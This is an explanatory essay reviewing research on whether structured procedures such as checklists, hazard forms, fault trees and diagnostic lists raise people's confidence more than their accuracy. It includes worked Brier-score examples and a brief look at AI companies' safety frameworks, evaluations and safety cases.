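# Do structured safety procedures raise confidence more than they raise accuracy?

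## What does it mean for a procedure to raise confidence more than accuracy?

A structured procedure is a fixed set of steps, questions or scores that people must work through before reaching a judgment. Examples include surgical checklists, hiring rubrics, risk matrices and the formal safety arguments that engineers write for railways and reactors. Organisations adopt these procedures to improve judgment, and some of the procedures do improve it. They may also make people more confident than the improvement warrants, but few studies have measured both confidence and accuracy.

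Suppose a company's review board decides whether new equipment is safe to install. For years its members read the file, talked for an hour and voted. Now they complete a form of forty questions, score every hazard from one to five and sign the last page, which takes a full day. The members feel surer of their verdicts, and so do the managers who receive the form. Nobody checks the approved equipment to see whether the verdicts are right more often than before. The form may have made the board more accurate or only more certain, and the members would feel much the same either way.

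### Confidence, accuracy and the gap between them

Confidence is how likely a person says their judgment is to be right, ideally stated as a probability ("I am 80% sure that this press is safe"). Accuracy is the share of judgments that are right or, for estimates such as a cost or a failure rate, how close they are to the truth. Checking how well the two agree requires a series of judgments, because a single case is weak evidence. If a board says it is 80% sure that a press is safe and the press then injures someone, the board may still have been reasonable, since 80% confidence allows for one wrong verdict in five.

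Psychologists usually get such a run of judgments from a calibration study. *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, a philosophy paper, describes a common version in which researchers ask people many questions with two possible answers, have them guess and state their confidence, and plot confidence against the proportion of guesses that were true. Calibration is how closely the two match at each level of confidence. A well-calibrated person is right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% confident, and about 90% of the time when they say 90%.

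A cruder measure is the confidence-accuracy gap, which is average stated confidence minus the share of judgments that are right. A positive gap is overconfidence and a negative one is underconfidence. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes two experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff that give an idea of the gap's size. In one, people were right 53% of the time and 68% confident on average, a gap of 15 points. In the other, people read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and 65% confident on average, a gap of 18 points.

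"Overconfidence" has other meanings in research, and *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) separates three: overestimating one's own performance, overrating it relative to other people's, and holding beliefs that are too precise. A person can show one of these without the others. On difficult tasks, for example, people tend to overestimate how well they did but wrongly believe that they did worse than others. A board that ranks itself above the boards of rival companies may therefore be overrating itself without being more confident in its judgments than their accuracy warrants.

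The effect of a procedure on the gap is the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy:

effect = (confidence with the procedure − confidence without it) − (accuracy with the procedure − accuracy without it)

Suppose that before the board started using the form, its members stated 70% confidence in every verdict and were right 60% of the time. With the form, they state 85% confidence and are right 62% of the time. Confidence rose by 15 points and accuracy by 2, so the effect is a 13-point widening of the gap between them, from 10 points to 23.

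Is the board better off? It is right slightly more often, which counts for something. But its probabilities are now worse, and the Brier score shows by how much. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where a right judgment counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For the board it works out as follows:

- Without the form: 0.60 × (0.70 − 1)² + 0.40 × (0.70 − 0)² = 0.054 + 0.196 = 0.250
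- With the form: 0.62 × (0.85 − 1)² + 0.38 × (0.85 − 0)² = 0.014 + 0.275 = 0.289

A person who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would score 0.250. The board scored the same before it had the form and scores worse now.

Overstated confidence does harm when someone acts on it. Suppose all these verdicts are approvals, and the company installs equipment only when the board is at least 80% sure. The board was 70% sure under the old system, so the company installed nothing, but it is 85% sure under the new one, so the company installs everything, even though 38 of every 100 approvals are mistaken.

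Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, set out a standard way of taking the Brier score apart, which shows where the loss arises:

Brier score = p(1 − p) + miscalibration − resolution

Here p is the share of judgments that are right. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between stated confidence and the actual success rate at each level of confidence. Resolution measures how much those success rates differ between levels, and so how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Since the board states the same probability every time, its resolution is zero and its miscalibration is the gap squared. The gain in accuracy lowered p(1 − p) from 0.240 to about 0.236. The wider gap raised miscalibration from 0.010 to about 0.053, a worsening roughly ten times as large as the improvement from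 accuracy.

### What else a procedure could do

The board's result is one of several that a form might produce. The table again starts from 70% confidence and 60% accuracy and assumes that members state one probability throughout.

| Result | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 0.250 |
| Both rise equally | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 0.220 |
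| Only confidence rises | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.280 |
| Only accuracy rises | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.210 |
| Confidence rises much more than accuracy | 85% | 62% | 23 points | 0.289 |

If confidence and accuracy rise equally, the extra confidence is justified, but members remain as overconfident as they were. If only accuracy rises, the overconfidence disappears without members feeling any different, so a survey asking whether the form had made them more confident would show no benefit.

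Calibration can also improve while average confidence and accuracy stay the same. Suppose another board reports 90% confidence on half its cases and 50% on the rest, but is right 70% of the time on each half. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the gap is zero, but its confidence is useless for telling which verdicts are more likely to be wrong. Its Brier score is 0.250. If a procedure helps the board tell strong cases from weak ones, so that its 90% verdicts are right 90% of the time and its 50% verdicts are right half the time, the score falls to 0.170 while both averages stay at 70%. A procedure that taught the board to say 70% for every case would also make it perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.210, but the board still couldn't say which approvals to worry about.

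Baranski and Petrusic had people make fine perceptual judgments, such as comparing how far two lines lay from a central marker, and rate their confidence in each. Telling people after every difficult trial whether they had been right improved their resolution but had no effect on their calibration. A study that reported only average confidence and average accuracy could miss such a change.

Whether a rise in confidence does harm also depends on how confident people were to begin with. Baranski and Petrusic found overconfidence on hard judgments and underconfidence on easy ones, and *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* puts the usual crossing point at around 80% accuracy. Consider a board that is right 90% of the time but only 75% confident. If a checklist makes it right 91% of the time and 88% confident, confidence has again risen far more than accuracy, with an effect of 12 points.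 Yet the gap between confidence and accuracy has shrunk from −15 points to −3, and the Brier score has improved from about 0.113 to 0.083. So a positive effect is not bad in itself, but it does harm when people were already confident enough or when it raises their confidence well above their accuracy.

### Whose confidence?

The form can also change the confidence of people outside the board. A plant manager reads it, then perhaps a regulator, and eventually the public may hear that the equipment "passed a forty-point safety review". The board members know that they guessed at question 17 and argued about question 30, but the manager sees only forty completed answers.

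The procedure can therefore move two groups' confidence in opposite directions. Writing down every doubt might lower the members' confidence from 80% to 70%, while the manager takes the long list as a sign of thoroughness and goes from 70% to 90%. An average over everyone would show a modest rise and hide both changes. It makes more sense to ask each group for its probability on the same claim, such as that the equipment will run for five years without a serious accident, and to score each group separately.

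Readers are poorly placed to correct for this by judging the work themselves. In *How and Why Decision Models Influence Marketing Resource Allocations*, Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues (2001) ran an experiment on two marketing problems from real companies, where they knew how the market had responded. Some participants had a specialised decision model, while others had the same data and an ordinary spreadsheet. Expert judges, standing in for managers, then assessed the resulting decisions and often could not distinguish the good ones from the poorer ones. The study concerned marketing budgets, but a manager with a completed hazard form faces the same difficulty, usually with less feedback.

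At worst, the result is false assurance, where people believe a system is safe because of safety work that could not have shown it to be unsafe. If every possible answer on the form leads to approval, the manager learns nothing from the approval, however carefully the members filled in the form.

### Better outcomes and satisfied users

Robert Clemen, a decision scientist at Duke University, distinguished two ways a decision method can be effective in *Improving and Measuring the Effectiveness of Decision Analysis* (2008), a chapter in Kugler, Smith and colleagues' *Decision Modeling and Behavior in Complex and Uncertain Environments*. He calls a method strongly effective if the people who use it achieve their objectives better in the long run. For the review board's form, that would mean fewer accidents or fewer good machines turned away. A method is weakly effective if it leads to choices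 that informed judges prefer before anyone has experienced the consequences.

Many people use "weak effectiveness" more loosely than Clemen does. In *Analysis Placebos* (2009), the consultants Douglas Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson argue that some popular methods may offer little beyond a feeling of improvement. They take weak effectiveness to mean that users preferred the results or were satisfied with the process, which is an easier test than Clemen's. Clemen proposed, for example, that a panel drawn from the same population as the decision-makers should rate the options on each relevant attribute, so that researchers could see whether the method tended to pick options that no alternative beat on every attribute. Such a panel might well prefer a choice that the decision-makers disliked. Organisations tend to measure the looser version, but neither version measures what happens after the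 decision.

Weak effectiveness does not guarantee strong effectiveness. Clemen notes that a technique could mislead decision-makers into thinking its recommendation is the best option when the alternatives would have turned out better. In 2008 he found virtually no research comparing decision analysis with other methods on strong effectiveness, and relatively little on weak effectiveness. Such research is difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened had the board rejected the press, and bad luck can spoil a good decision. The evidence therefore has to come from many decisions over a long period, ideally with some groups using the method and others not. Clemen suggested clinical trials in which patients with the same condition would choose treatments using different decision methods and researchers would then track their health.

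Surveys are much cheaper, but they mostly measure satisfaction or perceived usefulness, neither of which is confidence as defined above. Satisfaction is a feeling about the experience. The board's members may like the form because it gave everyone a turn to speak, or because it protects them if something goes wrong. To judge its usefulness, they have to imagine how the work would have gone without it. Of the three measures, only a stated probability is a claim about the verdict that later events can support or contradict.

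The measures can easily move in different directions. A form that exposed a serious hazard would be very useful and would lower the members' confidence that the equipment was safe. In the experiment by Lilien and colleagues, people with the specialised models made decisions that scored better on an index of likely revenue or profit, but they did not consistently report more satisfaction, more learning or greater usefulness. Their judgment improved, often without their noticing, which is the opposite of the pattern that Hubbard and Samuelson worry about and is evidence against assuming that procedures always feel better than they are. The experiment does not show what happened to confidence as a probability, because satisfaction and usefulness do not measure it.

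### Three procedures in AI safety

Companies that build the most capable AI models now have their own review boards, or something similar, and three structured procedures shape what the reviewers see.

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy linking the measured capabilities or risks of its strongest models to safeguards and release decisions. Many of the commitments are conditional. For example, a company may commit to adding security measures and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices create biological or chemical weapons. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had done so. Companies revise these policies often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them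 since February 2026.

An evaluation suite is a set of tests of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The tests range from multiple-choice questions to simulated office work and attempts at cyberattacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), companies and governments rely partly on the results to make highly consequential decisions about releasing models.

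A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lays one out as a diagram that runs from a top-level goal through subgoals to the supporting evidence. Reviewers test a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step of the argument if they were true.

The gap formula is harder to apply to any of these than to the board and its press. Bengio and colleagues report that the frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, so a company can reach a release decision without anyone stating a probability. They also found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The formula subtracts accuracy from average confidence, which requires both stated probabilities and a check on the decisions.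 Researchers would have to create these themselves, for instance by planting known faults in the material and asking reviewers how sure they are that they have found them all.

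## Why might a procedure make people surer without making them right more often?

To fill in the review board's forty-question form, members collect extra facts, discuss them, write down reasons, work through a list of hazards that somebody else drew up, and spend a whole day doing so. Each of these activities could raise confidence more than accuracy, but psychologists have mostly studied them one at a time. Such experiments can show how a form might mislead its users, but other parts of the same form may have the opposite effect.

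### More information

Many procedures make people gather more facts than they otherwise would. If the extra facts repeat what people already know, or are too hard to combine with the rest, accuracy will barely improve. People may still feel more confident in their decision because they have more information to base it on.

Slovic's *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973), a talk to investment researchers, included a well-known example. Paul Slovic and fellow psychologists recruited eight expert handicappers, people who predict horse races from the runners' records. Each looked through a list of 88 variables and picked the 5 they would most want to know, then the best 10, 20 and 40. They predicted each race from their first five variables and revised the prediction as the others arrived. Collins, in *Additional information*, gives the average results for picking the winner:

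| Variables available | Winners picked correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 40 | 17% | over 30% |

Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have picked the winner 10% of the time. With five variables, the handicappers did better than chance and had a good idea of how accurate they were. When they were given another 35 variables, their confidence rose by more than 11 percentage points, but their accuracy did not improve.

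According to Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), a blog post that reproduces part of the talk, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate with more information, two improved and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. They also became less consistent. When they judged the same race a second time, their rankings changed more if they had more variables to consider.

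Eight people is a tiny sample, and Slovic was describing a study still in progress. The handicappers had also chosen the most useful variables first, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding surplus information that they valued less. A long form may well collect that kind of information. Collins describes a similar result from 1965, when Oskamp gave psychologists more and more information for a clinical diagnosis. Their accuracy soon stopped improving, but their confidence kept rising.

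Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, report three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy. In one, college football experts predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams. They made a prediction after seeing six performance statistics, and another after each additional six, up to 30. Accuracy rose from 63% to 67% and confidence from 68% to 79%, so the gap grew from 5 points to 12, according to figures in psychologist Art Markman's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011).

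The extra statistics improved accuracy a little, but the growth in overconfidence would have almost exactly cancelled out that gain if everyone had stated the average confidence for every game. The Brier score, which measures overall forecast error, would then have been about 0.236 with either six or thirty statistics.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't account for their limited ability to use additional information. Markman adds that the statistics rarely all support the same conclusion, so having more of them makes it easier to pick the ones that fit a favourite story.

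In the racing and football experiments, people judged the same event several times, so repetition alone may have caused some of the added confidence. *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) avoided this problem by giving extra information to only half of the participants. Everyone predicted professional basketball games from the teams' win records and half-time scores, and half also learned the teams' names. The names made basketball fans more confident but made predictions less accurate, because participants gave less weight to the statistics and tended to favour familiar teams. In an experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

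More information can also reduce overconfidence. In *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, Peterson and Pitz (1986) asked some people to predict quantities by giving a range that they thought had a 5% chance of being too high and a 5% chance of being too low. The ranges were too narrow, which is a form of overconfidence, but as people received more information, their ranges became wider and their predictions more accurate. People with little information gave more extreme estimates and were more certain of them.

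The form of the question may explain the difference. Giving a range requires people to think about how far wrong they could be, while rating their confidence in a chosen winner lets them dwell on the evidence in its favour. Collecting more information can also improve accuracy, but only where that information predicts the outcome. In *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013), people who collected more information before making an estimate performed better, but they also scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking, so making everyone else collect as much might not help them equally.

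All of these experiments tested only part of a procedure. Participants received facts or sought them out, but had no fixed steps for combining them. A scoring rubric with a set weight for each variable might have made the extra variables useful to the handicappers, or at least harmless.

### Building a rationale

Most safety forms have a box for the basis of the conclusion, and most boards discuss cases before voting. Both require people to explain their views, and they may find their own explanations persuasive.

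In the first two of three studies in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995), people discussed a decision with others and then made a final choice alone. Discussing sports predictions raised confidence without improving accuracy, calibration or resolution. Confidence also rose when people discussed dilemmas about taking risks, where accuracy is harder to define.

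In Heath and Gonzalez's studies, participants often neither changed their answer nor became less sure of it after a discussion, even when everyone they talked to disagreed with them. Heath and Gonzalez concluded that people use discussion mainly to construct a rationale, rather than to learn from one another. Explaining a choice to others forces people to assemble a case for it, and the case makes them more confident. In the final study, people built a case for their position on their own, and their confidence rose without any discussion. Heath and Gonzalez describe this as a preliminary test, but it suggests that a reviewer filling in a form alone could become more confident in the same way.

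An experiment with imaginary insects points the other way. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen asked people to estimate how toxic different bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from features such as leg length and the number of spots on their backs. Participants made 250 practice estimates and were told the right answer after each one. For 20 of those estimates, chosen at random, some participants also had to explain their judgment well enough for another person to reproduce it.

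Having to write an explanation made people slightly less confident, as measured by how far off they thought their estimate was. Immediately after explaining, they expected errors about a fifth of a standard deviation larger than usual, but the effect was gone by the next estimate. This happened in two experiments, the first with 144 people, where toxicity depended on combinations of features, and the second with 110 people, where toxicity was a simple weighted sum of features.

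Writing explanations did not improve accuracy. In the tests after practice, people who had written explanations were off by 6.2 points in each experiment, while those who had only made estimates were off by 5.5 and 5.8 points, and there was no statistical evidence that explaining had helped. People who wrote more informative explanations did not make better estimates either. How well the reasons on a board's form are written may therefore be a poor guide to which verdicts a manager should trust.

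At least two differences between the tasks could account for why explaining raised confidence in one set of studies and lowered it in the other. Heath and Gonzalez had people argue for a position, while Hoffmann and colleagues had them describe how they reached an estimate, which can expose the guesswork in it. The bug estimators also found out after every practice trial how wrong they had been. A safety board may wait years for such feedback, and its members usually have to support a conclusion on its forms, so its situation looks more like the studies in which confidence rose.

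Earlier research on holding people accountable for their reasoning is also mixed. Hoffmann and colleagues describe experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) in which accountability left accuracy unchanged but improved calibration in one case and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in another. They also describe a finding by Langhe and others (2011) that people judged more accurately when they had to justify their reasoning than when they had to answer for their results. This difference could be because justifying their reasoning helped or because answering for their results made them less accurate.

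Procedures also involve discussion, case-building and justification. In the bug experiments, people wrote explanations on only 8% of practice trials, and always after making their estimate, when they could no longer change it.

### Looking only for support

If people naturally collect reasons for the answer they prefer, a procedure that requires them to list reasons may only record the ones they have already collected. Requiring reasons against that answer might reduce their confidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested both possibilities in *Reasons for Confidence*, using general-knowledge questions such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome.

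In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered one set of questions normally, choosing an answer and stating their confidence. For a second set, they first filled in a table with four spaces, for reasons supporting and opposing each of the two answers. They also rated the strength of every reason from one to seven. Only then did they choose an answer and state their confidence. The results for the 68 people who used the scale properly were:

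| Measure | Normal questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Confidence-accuracy gap | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| Miscalibration | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 |

Confidence fell by 2.3 points and accuracy rose by 4, so the procedure narrowed the gap between them by about 6 points. The changes in confidence, the gap, miscalibration and the Brier score were statistically significant, but the improvements in accuracy and resolution were not. Lower miscalibration accounted for a little under half of the improvement in the Brier score, so most of the benefit could have come from something other than more realistic confidence.

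Structured procedures don't always raise confidence more than accuracy. The table of reasons is a structured procedure, and it made people less sure and, if anything, more accurate.

The second experiment tested which part of the table produced the effect. Two hundred people answered 30 questions normally. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote reasons and then stated their confidence. Some wrote one reason supporting their answer, some wrote one against it, and others wrote one of each.

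Writing a reason for the chosen answer changed almost nothing. Average confidence was 72.2% before and 71.6% after, which suggests that people already had such a reason in mind. Writing a reason against the chosen answer reduced miscalibration from 0.015 to 0.009, which was statistically significant. But average confidence fell by less than a point, and the fall in overconfidence from 7.4 points to 5.2 could easily have been due to chance.

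In the study, miscalibration fell from 0.012 to 0.006 among people who wrote one supporting and one opposing reason. The drop was as large as the one from opposing reasons alone, but it was not statistically significant. The study is therefore less decisive evidence that only opposing reasons help than people often suggest when they cite it. It provides stronger evidence that a supporting reason does little than that an opposing reason works better than one of each.

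Koriat and colleagues found signs of why asking for both supporting and opposing reasons might disappoint. When people wrote both, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one. Opposing reasons were also hard to write, and 11 of the 66 people who had to write them gave mostly or only supporting reasons. Koriat and colleagues left those 11 out of the main comparison, but including them did not change the conclusion. A form with a box marked "arguments against approval" may get similarly half-hearted answers.

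In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, confidence rose with the total strength of the reasons people gave for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56) but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons they gave against it (0.00). The researchers suggest that having to look for objections lowers confidence in general, but that people still use supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence.

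The weak effect of a single supporting reason seems at odds with Heath and Gonzalez's finding that building a case raises confidence. Perhaps a first reason doesn't raise confidence because everyone already has one, while a longer case supplies reasons people would not otherwise have thought of. Neither set of experiments tested this by varying the length of the case.

### Lists that hide what they omit

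A reviewer who checks equipment for forty hazards and finds none may conclude that it is safe, even though it could have a hazard that wasn't on the list. Engineers face this problem when they use fault trees, diagrams that sort what could go wrong with a system into branches and sub-branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how people react when branches are missing.

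The example was a car that won't start. One group saw a full tree, with branches for the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism and so on, plus one for "all other problems". They imagined 100 such failures and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw the tree with three major branches removed. Failures from those branches should now have gone under "all other problems", so a person who noticed the omissions would have assigned many more failures to it.

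The *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (Decisions and Designs, Incorporated, 1977), a summary of research for the US Department of Defense, says that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing from a list of possible causes of car failure. They attributed too few failures to causes that weren't listed. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake as people with no special knowledge of cars.

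These estimates affect how confident a person should feel after checking a list, although they are not confidence ratings themselves. Suppose that a press has a 10% chance of a serious accident over five years, and that 60% of such accidents come from hazards on the board's form. If engineers remove every hazard on the form, the remaining risk is 4%. Board members who think the form covers 85% of accidents will put the risk at 1.5%. Across 200 presses, they would expect three accidents when they should expect eight, so the board would have become too confident even though the form had made the presses safer.

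In the fault-tree experiments, adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had relatively little effect on people's estimates. This suggests that a form does not necessarily seem more complete because it has more sub-questions. But splitting one branch into two made that kind of failure seem more important, so a form with five questions on electrical faults and one on operator error may distort the board's sense of which is more likely.

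*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports an experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but still failed to allow fully for missing branches. A doctor using a diagnosis list that omits the patient's disease might make a similar mistake.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate three of the possible reasons why people adjust too little for causes missing from a fault tree. People may struggle to think of causes that they can't see on the page, they may be unsure what belongs under each heading, or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Asking a board to think of three more hazards could help with the first problem, but clearer headings would help more with the second. If members trust the form's designer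 too much, it might help to tell them how often earlier versions missed something.

People can also stop looking for causes too early once they have a plausible explanation. The 1977 report describes experiments by Shaklee and Fischhoff on how people explain past events. Once people had one sufficient cause, they thought other possible causes were less likely to have played a part. If an incident form lists a familiar cause near the top, an investigator may tick it and look less carefully at the rest.

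The fault-tree experiments come close to testing a real procedure, since engineers use such trees. But participants only estimated how common different failures were. They didn't use the tree to approve a design or repair a car. The experiments show that an incomplete tree misleads people more than a complete one does, but not whether it is worse than having no tree, because nobody compared the participants with people who had none.

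### Effort and active involvement

People who have worked hard on a decision, or made choices along the way, may feel more control over how it turns out. The classic evidence comes from lotteries, where Ellen Langer reported in 1975 that people who had chosen their own ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people given one at random. Psychologists took this as a sign that choosing makes people feel more likely to win, and called the feeling an illusion of control.

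Klusowski et al. (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, point out that people may have kept the tickets they chose without believing those tickets were more likely to win. The tickets carried different football players, letters or symbols, so people may have liked the one they picked. They may also have expected to feel worse about giving up a winning ticket if they had chosen it themselves.

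Klusowski and two colleagues tested the belief directly in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either picked a number from one to six or received one at random, then decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to bet on it. Both groups bet an average of 21 cents. In another, people rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. Those who chose their numbers averaged 5.49, and those who didn't averaged 5.45. The first nine experiments, seven with lotteries and two with chocolates, found no effect of choice.

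Klusowski et al. checked whether the measures were too crude to pick up a difference by running a lottery in which some numbers had better odds. People who could choose their number bet 25 cents on average and people who couldn't bet 20, so the measure could detect an effect when choosing gave people a real advantage. When every number had the same odds, both groups bet 18 cents.

The researchers did find a small effect when they asked for probabilities. In a lottery with three identical boxes, people who picked a box gave it a 35.6% chance of holding the prize, while people who received a box gave it 32.1%. But about three-quarters of participants gave their box exactly the odds implied by chance. The difference came from a minority who thought some boxes were luckier than others. Those people pick their lucky box if they can, but random assignment gives them that box only a third of the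 time. If choosing had created the belief, people would have given their favourite box better odds after choosing a box than after receiving one at random, and in four experiments they did not.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that choice alone makes people overconfident. Other researchers had cited Langer's paper more than 5,000 times, so the results also show that even a famous finding can be fragile. Most of the other experiments in this section are decades old and much smaller, so their effect sizes deserve some caution.

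Choosing a box takes a moment, however, whereas completing the board's form takes a day. Klusowski et al. note that other kinds of active involvement may explain some results that researchers had attributed to choice. A manager who spends an afternoon changing assumptions in a what-if planning tool and watching the forecasts change is far more involved than someone picking a lottery ticket. The lottery experiments do not rule out that this kind of work affects confidence.

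Some evidence from other studies suggests that extra effort alone does not make people surer. In Koriat and colleagues' experiment, writing a supporting reason took more effort than answering normally but did not raise confidence. Explaining an estimate was also extra work for the people judging bugs, and it made them less sure. However, neither task was very long or gave people the satisfaction of finishing something substantial. A better test would give two groups the same information and final question, have one group complete a laborious but uninformative form, and compare the groups' stated probabilities.

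### Combining the ingredients

Koriat and colleagues' table of reasons is the clearest test among these experiments of a complete procedure against unaided judgment, and it reduced overconfidence. Most of the experiments in which confidence rose more than accuracy tested information or discussion without fixed steps for using it. This pattern fits better with the idea that procedures make people too sure when people gather facts and supporting arguments without having to look for objections than with the idea that structure itself does so, which it gives little support.

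A step that improves judgment on one task may only raise confidence on another. The 1977 defence research summary describes experiments by Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff in which people estimated how many members a category had. Listing every example they could remember before estimating improved their estimates on one task but made no difference on another. Decisions and Designs, Incorporated warned that using such a method "where it is ineffective may increase confidence without improving performance".

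The details of a step also matter. Koriat and colleagues tried a shorter version of their table with 44 people, who wrote one reason for each answer before choosing. This version looked much like the full one but did not improve calibration. The researchers suspected that people had privately settled on an answer before writing anything, and instructions on a form cannot prevent that.

The board's form could therefore help or harm, depending on its contents. Forty questions might bring in unneeded facts that raise members' confidence, while a demanding section on reasons to reject the equipment might lower it. An incomplete hazard list could raise it again. Researchers can't predict the total effect by adding up results from separate experiments, because the steps may affect one another. They would have to compare boards that use the whole form with boards that use none, and ideally with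 boards whose form lacks one section.

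## What do checklists do to confidence, accuracy and outcomes in medicine?

Medical researchers have often compared people who use a checklist with people who don't, and a few have measured confidence as well as accuracy. A diagnostic checklist helps a doctor judge what is wrong with a patient, so researchers can measure both whether the judgment is right and how sure the doctor is of it. A surgical checklist reminds a team to do things they already know how to do, such as giving the antibiotic or counting the sponges, so researchers measure its success by what happens to the patients. For surgical checklists, the nearest equivalent of confidence is how safe the staff believe their patients to be.

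Some diagnostic checklists are process checklists, which guide doctors' thinking with questions such as "what else can it be?" Others are content checklists, which provide medical knowledge, such as a list of diseases that cause breathlessness.

### Nine heart tracings, read twice

An experiment in Rotterdam tested both kinds of checklist and measured confidence and accuracy. Forty-two first-year trainee general practitioners read nine electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Three were normal, three showed a common, easily recognised rhythm disorder, and three showed poor blood supply to the heart muscle, which is harder to spot. For each ECG, the trainees gave a diagnosis, rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and said how they would manage the patient.

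A week later, the trainees read the same nine ECGs again with a checklist, though nobody told them the ECGs were the same. Half had a process checklist about cognitive biases, and the other half had a content checklist of features to examine, which Dutch trainees already learn to use. The researchers excluded three very inexperienced trainees from the second set of results.

| Measure | Without a checklist | With a checklist |
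|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Fit between confidence and accuracy (R²) | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Correct decisions about treatment or referral (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Time per ECG | 189 seconds | 144 seconds |

The improvement in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.070), and confidence did not change. The researchers concluded that the checklists had made trainees less overconfident. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, but if it is correct, it would be direct evidence against the idea that procedures raise confidence more than accuracy.

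No control group read the ECGs twice without a checklist, so practice may explain the gain. The researchers suspected a small learning effect. The trainees were 45 seconds faster per tracing with the checklist, which supports that suspicion, since the extra steps should have slowed them down.

The trainees were also not overconfident on average to begin with, so a checklist had no average overconfidence to remove. If a rating of 5.5 out of 10 means 55%, their confidence matched their accuracy exactly, and with a checklist they became underconfident by 8 points. The scale started at 1, so 5.5 could also mean 50%, in which case they were underconfident from the start.

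Trainees were somewhat overconfident on the difficult tracings, which the average hides. They got 37% of these right at first with an average confidence of 5.2, a gap of about 15 points if 5.2 is read as 52%. The gap was about 3 points with the content checklist and about 14 with the process checklist. Those two figures come from groups of 18 and 21 people who read three tracings each, so they are only weak evidence that the content checklist helped on the difficult tracings.

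The statistics for overconfidence are also inconsistent. The researchers reported that it fell with Z = −3.10 and p = 0.055, but a Z of −3.10 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. The same Z appears beside the result for time, so it may be a copying error. If the p-value is correct, Z should be about −1.9 and the fall was not quite significant. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction, did not change significantly (p = 0.554).

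With a checklist, R², which shows how closely differences in confidence between trainees followed differences in their accuracy, rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The more confident trainees were more reliably the more accurate ones. This is useful, but it doesn't show calibration, which would mean that trainees who were 60% confident were right 60% of the time. R² would have stayed the same if every trainee had added two points to every rating. It also can't show whether a trainee knew which of their own diagnoses were wrong. The researchers reported no test of the change in R², and a rough calculation that treats the two readings as separate samples gives a p-value between 0.1 and 0.15.

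Trainees were no more confident on average after a second reading with a checklist. This is modest evidence against the hypothesis, because both the extra work and the second look could have raised their confidence.

### When the answer is not on the list

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment with a content checklist (*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, 2021). Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, they watched a video, chose from 30 tests, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 10 to 100.

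The control group did nothing more. Another group also wrote down and ranked the diagnoses they were considering. The remaining students did the same with the help of a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis for only three of each student's six cases, and the researchers warned students that it might not be there.

With the confidence ratings read as percentages, the results were:

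| Procedure | Share right | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59% | 10 points |
| Writing down diagnoses | 53% | 65% | 12 points |
| List that included the right diagnosis | 75% | 73% | −2 points |
| List that omitted the right diagnosis | 43% | 68% | 25 points |

When the list included the right diagnosis, the students' accuracy rose by 26 points and their overconfidence disappeared. When it didn't, they were 9 points more confident than the control group, a statistically significant difference, and slightly but not significantly less accurate.

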